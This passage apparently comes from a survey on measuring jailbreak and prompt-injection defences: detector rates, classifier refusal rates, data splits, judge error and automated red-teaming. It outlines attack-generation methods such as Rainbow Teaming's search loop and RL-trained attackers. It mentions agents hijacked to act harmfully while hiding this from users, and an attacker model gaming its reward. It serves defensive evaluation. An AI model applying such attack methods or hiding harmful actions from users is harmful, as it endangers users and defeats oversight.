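| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% target | Detection at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

MTK had the highest AUROC of any detector on any model, but at the 1% target the simple probe caught more than twice as many attacks. Even the perplexity filter, which flags improbable strings of text, nearly matched MTK at 1%. Overall, the filter ranked prompts barely better than guessing because it missed most fluent attacks, but it caught every SAA prompt.

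These averages give each attack family equal weight, and one family has only 19 prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and the team used its own adaptation of it for Llama-3. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. A report on a detector should give the detection rate for each family at a stated false-positive rate, and the false-positive rate the detector reached on realistic traffic.

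### Refusals on production traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for detectors running at much lower rates. The researchers started with written rules describing forbidden and permitted content and had a language model generate examples of each. They then trained one classifier to check users' inputs and another to check the protected model's output as it appeared.

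The permitted content for a detector of chemical-weapons requests included harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests on other subjects, such as hacking. Adding this content improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already contained a pool of ordinary benign text. Because these examples make harmless requests easier to recognise, the detector can probably use a stricter threshold without raising more false alarms. Benign examples can also resemble forbidden content too closely. The team excluded those generated by its automated red-teaming because they made the training data noisier.

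Human red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. But this prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

A later system, aimed only at chemical weapons, was far more practical. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations and could not exceed 5% for single-turn ones. On OR-Bench, it could rise by at most 5 points. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers added 0.38 points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations. With the classifiers, the model refused over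 95% of a held-out set of jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them.

The 0.38 points and the 3,000 hours therefore come from different systems. The team evaluated the practical system with automated tests, and red-teamers had not attacked it directly. The team also built an improved version of the first system, with the same rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

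Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using both human red-teamers and production traffic. The fourth system checks every exchange with a probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute, and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which would be far too much to refuse but is acceptable when a second check follows. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where its decisions did not affect users, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

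In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
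| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which exaggerates the progress. The earlier figure counted conversations, which can contain many queries, and it came from classifiers with different rules guarding a different model. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like improvement was much smaller. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two before it. Its main improvement was that it needed about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage system it replaced.

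Its advantage in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. The red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. With a single discovery, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the rate measured for the oldest design. The team also changed the bounty payments and half of the questions between the earlier and later tests.

The production figures are a second test of whether thresholds transfer. The team had calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, and in production they refused a smaller share. This error is better for users than the one Tehabsim and colleagues found with Dolly, but the detectors may have missed attacks they could have caught within the 0.1% limit. The rate may have been lower because WildChat's anonymous users sent more suspicious prompts than Claude's customers do.

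The refusal rate on live traffic includes refusals of real attacks, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate, but it does set an upper limit on false alarms. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million queries can produce at most 500 false alarms. Checking such a low rate takes a large sample. Ruling out a false-positive rate of 0.05% at 95% confidence would take about 6,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

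A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If chemistry makes up 1% of a service's traffic, blocking an extra 3.4% of it adds only 0.034 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A team could therefore meet a strict limit on average traffic and still make its product unreliable for chemists. It should set a separate limit for the specialists whose work most resembles the harm it wants to stop.

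## Splitting the data and scoring the responses

Two teams can test the same model on the same collection of prompts and publish very different success rates. The rate depends on which prompts a team kept out of training, how it screened them, how many responses it sampled and how it judged those responses.

### What each split leaks

A team that trains a defence has to keep some prompts back for testing. Assigning prompts at random, for example 80% to training and 20% to testing, is the simplest method, but it works badly for jailbreaks because most attack datasets combine a limited number of harmful requests with a limited number of templates.

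Suppose a team applies 20 templates, each from a different attack family, to 50 requests to make 1,000 prompts. After a random split, practically every request and template in the test set also appears in training. A detector could then do well on the test by memorising the 50 requests or the 20 templates.

The team learns much more if it holds out ten requests and four templates. That sorts the prompts into four groups:

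| | 16 templates used in training | 4 new templates |
|---|---|---|
| **40 requests used in training** | 640 prompts for training | 160 prompts: new disguise only |
| **10 new requests** | 160 prompts: new request only | 40 prompts: both new |

If the detector catches 95% of new requests in familiar templates but only 40% of familiar requests in new templates, the team should collect more attack families, since adding requests would do little.

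Every way of splitting the data leaves some route for information to pass from training to testing.

| Split | What the test measures | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Performance on more of the same data | Requests, templates, near-copies and the source's style |
| By harmful request | New requests in familiar disguises | Templates and the source's style |
| By attack family | Familiar requests in new disguises | Requests, and tactics shared with related families |
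| By source | Prompts that somebody else collected | Requests and templates copied between datasets |
| By date | Attacks that appeared after training | Old attacks that people reposted later |

Near-copies need to stay on the same side of the split, whichever splitting method a team chooses. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in documents, pairs each attack that depends on a trigger with a nearly identical attack that does not. The researchers assigned each pair as a whole to either training or testing. With a random 80/20 split, about 80% of the test attacks would have had their counterpart in the training data.

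Requests and attack families can also be confounded in the data. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published prompts for SAA, the attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix, all make the same harmful request. A detector that misses them might be failing on the attack or on that one request, so the team also tried SAA on 850 different requests. The MTK detector still missed nearly all of them on Llama-3, so the attack itself caused the misses.

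Splitting the data by date best matches conditions after release, when a defence trained on past attacks faces later ones. The relevant date is an attack's first known appearance, which can be long before a team collects it, as with the prompts that took months to spread from Discord to Reddit. The test period should also begin after the underlying language model's training data ends, because that data may otherwise include online text about the attacks.

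### Holding out a whole source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a random split can overstate a detector's performance. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents, and benign text such as office emails. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four models and tested them in two ways. In cross-validation, the prompts are split randomly into five groups, and each group in turn serves as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on every dataset except one and is tested on the one left out.

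| Model | AUROC, random groups | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of attack and benign pairs that the probe ranked the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

One likely reason is that a prompt's source often reveals its label. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier given the same Llama activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time.

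For example, after training on some of the Enron emails, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. When it had seen none of them, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. A company that installed the probe to check its own email would be in the second situation, because the probe would not have trained on that company's email.

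Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of an attack family, or the only examples labelled by a particular standard. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them hardly changed the result, so Fomin does not claim they caused the gap. The pooled AUROC also combines scores from probes trained on different data. If their scores fall in different parts of the scale, pooling them will lower the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

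Detection rates varied so much between datasets and models that an average is not a reliable guide to the result on any one dataset. When the dataset being tested was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of plain harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, detection was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

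Two datasets with different names may also share much of their content. Fomin treated Gandalf and Mosscap as one source because both contain attempts to extract a password from a model with the same system prompt. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) kept nine datasets out of training and removed duplicates within and across datasets. This was sensible because its training and held-out data both included jailbreaks collected online.

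A team can reduce the problem when it builds the data. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* inserted each attack into the middle of a benign document and used untouched documents from the same collection as benign examples. The source therefore does not indicate the label, and attack and benign examples have similar lengths.

Holding out a source can test a detector's threshold as well as its ranking. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and checks whether it still works on each held-out dataset. Fomin points out that none of these tests involves an attacker who adapts. Holding out sources also does not show how quickly a detector goes out of date.

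### Screening prompts by how models respond

Many teams test candidate prompts on a few models and keep the prompts that give interesting results. This selection can change the measured success rate more than switching models would.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) created a pool of prompts by running four published attack methods against four small open-weight development models. A random sample of 500 prompts from the pool succeeded 53.1% of the time on ten other models, while the 500 that had worked on the most development models succeeded 81.8% of the time.

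The harder test was worse at telling models apart. With random prompts, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 39 of the 45 pairs of models. With the most successful prompts, that number fell to 32, because most models failed most of the test. Taking the most successful prompts for each harmful request in turn gave a success rate of 73.3% and separated 38 pairs.

When screening its requests, MLCommons favoured those that most models refused but at least two of twelve answered unsafely. Maple and colleagues took the unsafe answers as evidence that a request could produce real harm.

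This combination is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, a request that all twelve models handled safely would still receive two or more unsafe verdicts about 12% of the time. Among the roughly 12,000 requests that MLCommons screened, hundreds could have qualified this way, and ranking requests by their number of safe responses would have put them near the top. Human reviewers then chose requests with a clearly harmful purpose, which would have removed harmless questions but could not show that any model had actually given harmful help.

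The published rates are consistent with some of this. Each selected request had drawn responses judged unsafe from at least two of the twelve screening models, or 16.7%. The eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses to the same plain requests only 11.08% of the time. These models may have been safer, but the rate would also fall if some of the unsafe verdicts in screening arose by chance and did not recur.

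A team should never report a success rate computed from the same responses it used to screen prompts. If each of 1,000 prompts works 10% of the time, about 100 will work on the first run. A dataset made from those 100 will have a 100% success rate on that run, but only about ten of them will work on the next.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that the prompts and the judge measure those quantities accurately. They liken failing the first to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

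Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. One attack, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. It succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request. But for generation exploitation, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to choose the most harmful. They sampled only one response per request for GCG. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

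To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses at each setting from two Llama 2 models. At almost every setting, about 20% of single responses were harmful. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others that had practically no chance before a small one, which is often enough to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

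Papers should therefore report the temperature and the number of tries with any success rate, and compare it with a fair baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature and got at least one response scored as harmful for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each. The best had a success rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the plain request 50 times. Llama 2 is old, but tests of newer models need the same baseline.

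Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests to break AI companies' usage policies, but many do not, which also affects the 83%. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. One request on adult content is for tips on using dating apps. A model that answers such requests has a high success rate on the test without being unsafe.

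### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

The MLCommons benchmark avoids several of these problems by testing each model on harmful requests twice, once in plain form and once after a jailbreak has transformed them. The settings and the judge stay the same, so the difference between the two results is the effect of the jailbreak, as far as the judge can measure it.

Maple and colleagues chose models by a fixed rule to avoid favouring particular ones. They ranked the open-weight chat models available from one hosting company by downloads over the previous month, and allowed one model per developer in each of two size classes. The rule produced ten models, but two became unavailable when the host changed its service. The remaining eight were three smaller models and five larger ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS 120B.

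The test used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven harms, and twelve attacks that covered all eight categories of the MLCommons taxonomy. The team dropped one attack from the analysis because the judge could not assess its results properly. Dropping it removed the whole category of content framing and deception, the one that seems closest to the false pretexts that the espionage group used against Claude.

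The judge rates each response on two scales from 0 to 2. One measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives practical help. For most harms, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a response that endorses a crime can count as unsafe even if it gives no practical help.

The headline measure is the Resilience Gap. If *NVR* is the non-violating rate, meaning the share of responses that the judge accepts as safe, then

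$$\text{Resilience Gap} = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

| Harm | Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
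| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The rate of unsafe responses varies widely between harms when the requests are plain, but much less under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks stop models from recognising requests they would otherwise refuse, so the rate rises most for the harms that models refuse most reliably. A judge that wrongly flags many responses to jailbreaks, whatever their subject, would also make the rates look similar. Some of the rates for plain requests are very imprecise; the 1.56% for violent crimes, for example, represents three unsafe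 responses out of 192.

The overall average describes neither size class well. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. With so few models, size may not be the cause.

### Three models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning the judge found fewer unsafe responses to their jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues give three possible explanations, but their results cannot distinguish between them. The models may have failed to understand the transformed prompts or may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or the judge may have failed to understand harmful responses written in an unusual form.

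Failure to understand seems the least likely of these as a general explanation, since all three models are large and capable. Recognition could mean either that a model detects the harmful request despite the disguise or that it refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak.

A further experiment could separate most of these possibilities by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. A model that cannot understand the disguised request would give an irrelevant answer, one that reacts to the style would refuse, and one that identifies the request would answer it properly. People would also have to read a sample of the responses to harmful requests to find any harm the judge missed.

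Jailbreaks can still be useful against a model when the true gap is negative, because the gap compares the average attack with a plain request, and an attacker can try all eleven attacks. Suppose plain requests succeed 10% of the time and each attack succeeds 8% of the time, a gap of −2 points. If the attacks succeed independently, at least one of the eleven will work on 60% of requests.

The benchmark covers single text prompts sent to open-weight models. It does not test long conversations, agents or closed commercial models. Maple and colleagues changed the models, requests, attacks and judge after version 0.5, so the fall in the gap from 19.8 points to 7.57 does not show that models have improved.

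### Correcting for judge error

A team can correct a success rate for the judge's mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true success rate is *α*, the judge will on average report

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \alpha + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \alpha)$$

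The first term counts harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second counts safe responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how a judge can distort a comparison. Solving it for *α* gives the correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports a success rate of 10%. The corrected rate is

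$$\frac{0.10 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%$$

Nearly half of the apparent successes were false alarms, even though the judge was right about 95% of safe responses.

When success rates are low, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Changing the sensitivity in this example to 80% or 100% would move the corrected rate only to 6.7% or 5.3%. But if the team estimated the specificity from 100 safe responses, five of which the judge flagged, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from about 1.6% to 11%. The corrected success rate would be 9.5% if the false-alarm rate were 1.6%, and the formula would give a negative number if it were above 10%. A team that measures low success rates therefore needs people to label many safe responses as well as harmful ones.

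A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. On the first model, it catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, while on the second the figures are 90% and 30%. In practice, Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often marked as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. A team should measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

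The formula confirms that the error rates MLCommons measured for its judge cannot hold for the main test. When checked against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. With these error rates, the corrected rates of harmful responses would be −59% for the plain requests and −42% under attack, which is impossible because a rate cannot be negative.

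The labelled responses came from only 15 requests, tried with ten attacks on twelve models. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88. One person labelled each of the other 819. Maple and colleagues found that the labels varied more with the model than with the annotator, so they plan to use a wider range of models next time.

Judge error can distort the Resilience Gap even though each model is tested twice. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. If they differ, the judge can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose 8% of responses are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 84% of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to plain requests and 13% of safe responses to jailbreaks, the measured rates will be 11.3% and 18.7%, almost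 exactly the published pair. Judge error probably does not explain the whole gap, because the 21-point gap among the smaller models would require a much larger rise in false alarms, but the published results do not rule out a substantial contribution.

MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. The team intends this to offset some of the error, but false alarms do not cancel out in a ratio. If the true rates are 4% for the model and 1% for the reference, the ratio is 4 and the model should get the lowest grade, "Poor". With a judge that has a 10% false-alarm rate and 84% sensitivity, the measured rates would be 13.0% and 10.7%, a ratio of 1.2, and the model would get a "Good".

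A more basic problem is that the judge may apply a different standard from the one that matters. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that the HarmBench judge had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter test, which was whether someone could act on the help given. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, but even at 20%, most of the marked responses would be of little practical use. If a judge reported a 10% success rate and 7.5% of those successes met the stricter test, they would represent actionable help in 0.75% of all attempts. The judge might also have missed some actionable responses, which this audit could not reveal because it checked only responses marked as harmful.

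The lower figure is suited to estimating how much harm a model could do. A developer who wants to know whether the model follows its rules may reasonably count a response as a successful attack if it agrees to help but gives poor instructions. Anyone who publishes the rate should state which standard the judge applied.

### Private, public and regenerated tests

Maple and colleagues published the method, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates, but withheld the attack prompts, the names of the attacks and the code. They explain that developers can train on public prompts and raise their scores without making their models more robust, and that attackers can use the same prompts. The risk from attackers is greater for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Nobody can take back a published attack, so the team judged each release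 by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

The best argument for publishing a test is that outsiders can find its mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, but only because Chu and colleagues had released the requests. The SAA prompts had also been released, so Tehabsim and colleagues could see that they shared one request. A private test may have similar faults that outsiders cannot notice. MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no connection to MLCommons would provide stronger assurance.

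Maple and colleagues left closed models out of the benchmark, partly because sending prompts to another company's service would give that company a copy. The test is still not entirely private, because the plain requests came from a public practice set. A model trained to refuse the requests in that set would have a lower unsafe rate on them. Unless the training also helped against the attacks, the model's Resilience Gap would be larger, making it look less resilient. MLCommons plans to take future requests from a hidden set.

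A sensible compromise is to keep the current test private, let independent reviewers check a random sample of it, and publish the less dangerous parts when a new version replaces it.

Regenerating the test is another way to limit training on known prompts. Zhang and colleagues' method, JBDistill, starts with a list of harmful requests, uses them in existing attacks on a few development models, and selects the most useful prompts. Every tested model then gets the same prompts, which makes comparisons fairer than attacking each model separately. To make a new edition, the team adds recent models and attacks and reruns the process, with little human work.

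To check whether a new edition would rank models in the same order, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test without any of the original prompts and compared the rankings of ten models. The rank correlation was 0.822, so four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing between two close competitors could get a different answer from each edition. The choice of development models mattered little. When they removed the Llama or Gemma models from the process, success rates on other models from the same family fell by less than two points.

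New prompts from the same generator may still resemble prompts a model was trained on. In this test, both editions used the same 200 public requests from HarmBench and the same attack methods. A developer could train on an old edition, or use the published process to generate unlimited training prompts, and score better on the next edition without making the model more robust to other attacks. Changing the requests and attack methods between editions would make this harder. The process produces no benign prompts, so a team has to test over-refusal separately.

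Each new edition may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare. To measure the change, the team can run several unchanged models on both editions. If the average attack success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the new edition is harder, and a new model that scores 30% on it may be no weaker than one that scored 20% on the old edition.

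## Finding new attacks before they spread

A regenerated test still relies on attack methods that somebody has already found. To add a new kind of attack to a dataset, a developer has to discover one, preferably before it reaches the forums where users copy templates. Both people and software can search for new attacks. They differ mainly in how many new kinds they find, what each one costs to find, and whether real users would try anything similar. Most of the recent programmes look for ways to hijack agents with hidden instructions, so their results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

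### Expert teams and bug bounties

Experts can notice weaknesses that nobody asked them to look for. Google DeepMind's staff found the first successful hijacking attacks on Gemini by hand. But Shi and colleagues say that manual testing soon became impossible to scale, because the model's responses varied from run to run and new versions kept arriving. Each successful attack also takes more work to find as the defence improves, because more attempts fail.

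A bug bounty pays outsiders for the attacks they find. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for hijacking production agents, which the AI developer Reflection is sponsoring with other laboratories. Attacks on production agents should be more realistic than attacks on simulated ones, because they have to work against software that customers use.

A contest's payment rules influence which attacks people look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Competitors had a reason to keep searching after the first success, because a shorter prompt could take the prize, but the rule favoured terse attacks over the long pretexts a fraudster might use. A developer that wants new kinds of attack should pay well for the first example of a tactic and little for variants of it.

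### Open competitions

The 464 participants in the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed produced 8,648 successful attacks in three weeks, far more than an expert team could. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its final message to the user. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the platform and the models.

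The cost looks very different when counted per kind of attack. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in every submission, then grouped more than 150,000 labels into 27 strategies, which works out to about $1,500 of prize money per strategy. The cost per new strategy must have been higher, because many of the 27 were already familiar. For example, two of the three most successful were old forms of social engineering: telling the agent to stop thinking critically, and promising rewards or threatening punishment.

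A few participants contributed much of the value. One person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successful attacks on two models rose sharply at about the time participants discovered such reusable templates. Organisers are therefore partly paying for the chance that someone like this will enter, which is more likely with a larger crowd.

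When the team replayed a selection of the successful attacks, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. It was 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Attacks that broke the most robust model transferred widely, unlike those that broke the weakest ones, so a developer will learn more by offering prizes for breaking its strongest model.

Competitions can also find attacks before a model is released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 that tested 22 models, several of them unreleased at the time. The hijacking competition held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Regular rounds can help developers notice when a tactic that used to fail starts working.

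### Searching a grid of attacks

An automated search can work through the same grid of harms and attack families that a team uses to plan a dataset. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution. Its grid, called an archive, had ten harms and ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells could hold one prompt.

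After filling the archive with simple prompts, the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive, and pick a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's harm, then its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model.
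5. Have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt obtained, and keep whichever prompt led to the more harmful response.

This method's main advantage is that it moves prompts between cells. A role-play that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. Versions of the search that started from scratch each time, or that rewrote prompts only within their own cell, found fewer working attacks.

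After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral and Vicuna. These figures are the share of cells that ended up with a working attack, and they exclude the tens of thousands of candidates the search discarded. They are therefore not comparable with the competition's success rate of about 3%, which counts every attempt. A run took 14,000 batches of model calls and typically about two days on a large computing cluster.

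Discarding near-copies keeps one attack from filling much of the archive. Without this step, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had found a few effective prompts and spread them across the grid, so a team that looked only at the success rate would have preferred the worse dataset.

The grid also limits what the search can discover. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed the categories in advance, and their ten styles include role-play, slang and misspellings but not encodings or attacks that build up over a conversation. The program could fill every cell without trying either. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one, which preserves good attacks that the original method would have discarded, but someone still has to choose the categories.

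### Training an attacker

An attacker model can be trained by reinforcement learning without a grid. It writes an attack for a given request, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response. Training then makes high-scoring attacks more likely. This can produce tactics that nobody listed in advance, but it can also teach the attacker to repeat the first tactic that works.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Microsoft, as they report in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their method generates a group of attacks on the same request and compares each attack's score with the group's average. If one style scores slightly above average, the attacker uses it more often, which leaves fewer examples of other styles to learn from. Over many rounds, the attacks became less varied. The team tried two published remedies, but neither solved the problem.

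A novelty reward tries to prevent this collapse by paying the attacker for being different. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Beutel and colleagues that converts attacks into lists of numbers representing their meaning and uses these to encourage variety. A simple reward of this kind would be

$$\text{reward}(x) = s(x)\left(1 - \max_{x' \in H} \text{sim}(x, x')\right)$$

where *s(x)* is the judge's score for attack *x*, *H* is the set of earlier attacks, and *sim* is a similarity between 0 and 1. An attack that scores 0.9 but has a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one earns 0.045. A weaker attack that scores 0.3 with a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.18, so the attacker has a reason to develop it. Multiplying the two parts matters. If the reward simply added them, the attacker could do well by writing varied nonsense.

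No automatic similarity score can reliably distinguish a new tactic from an old one, because a familiar role-play can look new once the attacker rewords it or applies it to another crime. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Training the attacker and defender together raised the attacks' average perplexity from 8.62 to 24.74, but random characters would also score highly. Similarity scores and perplexity can help keep a search varied, but people still have to label a sample of the results to count the new tactics.

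### How a weak judge corrupts the search

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary responses can still ruin a search for new attacks, because the search keeps every attack the judge labels successful. If few attacks work, most of the saved ones may be false positives. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning then learns from these errors and produces more of them.

When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their comparison judge with the score from a safety classifier, Llama Guard, the search found prompts that scored better on Llama Guard but worse when GPT-4 judged the responses. The search also nearly stopped improving once the scores reached their maximum. Comparing two responses avoids that limit, but a search can still exploit a judge that consistently prefers the wrong response.

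The search's apparent success also depended on the judge. When the search targeted 100 specific behaviours from JailbreakBench, Llama Guard classified attacks on 41 behaviours as successful, while JailbreakBench's own classifier did so for seven. In a separate test on cyberattacks, automated judges marked every prompt in the archives as a success. Human experts agreed with 80% to 94% of those verdicts, depending on the target model.

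Attackers can also earn rewards by avoiding the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker model would sometimes answer the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt to make the target answer it. They gave a score of zero to outputs with signs of this, such as numbered lists. They also penalised defenders for switching to another writing system, which could confuse the judge.

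Hijacking attacks are often easier to score than jailbreaks. In Google DeepMind's tests, a program could check whether the agent had sent the private information to the attacker. This pass-or-fail check leaves less room for error, but it gives the search little guidance when every attempt fails. Shi and colleagues therefore scored failed attempts by how closely the agent's output matched the command the attacker wanted. A jailbreak has no single correct output to compare against, so automated search for jailbreaks depends much more on the quality of the judge.

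### Training attackers and defenders together

An attacker that trains against an unchanging model can run out of things to learn. In self-play, the defender trains at the same time, so an attack that worked yesterday may stop working and the attacker has to find another. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used this method to build an automated red-teamer. Each round of training for hijacking works as follows:

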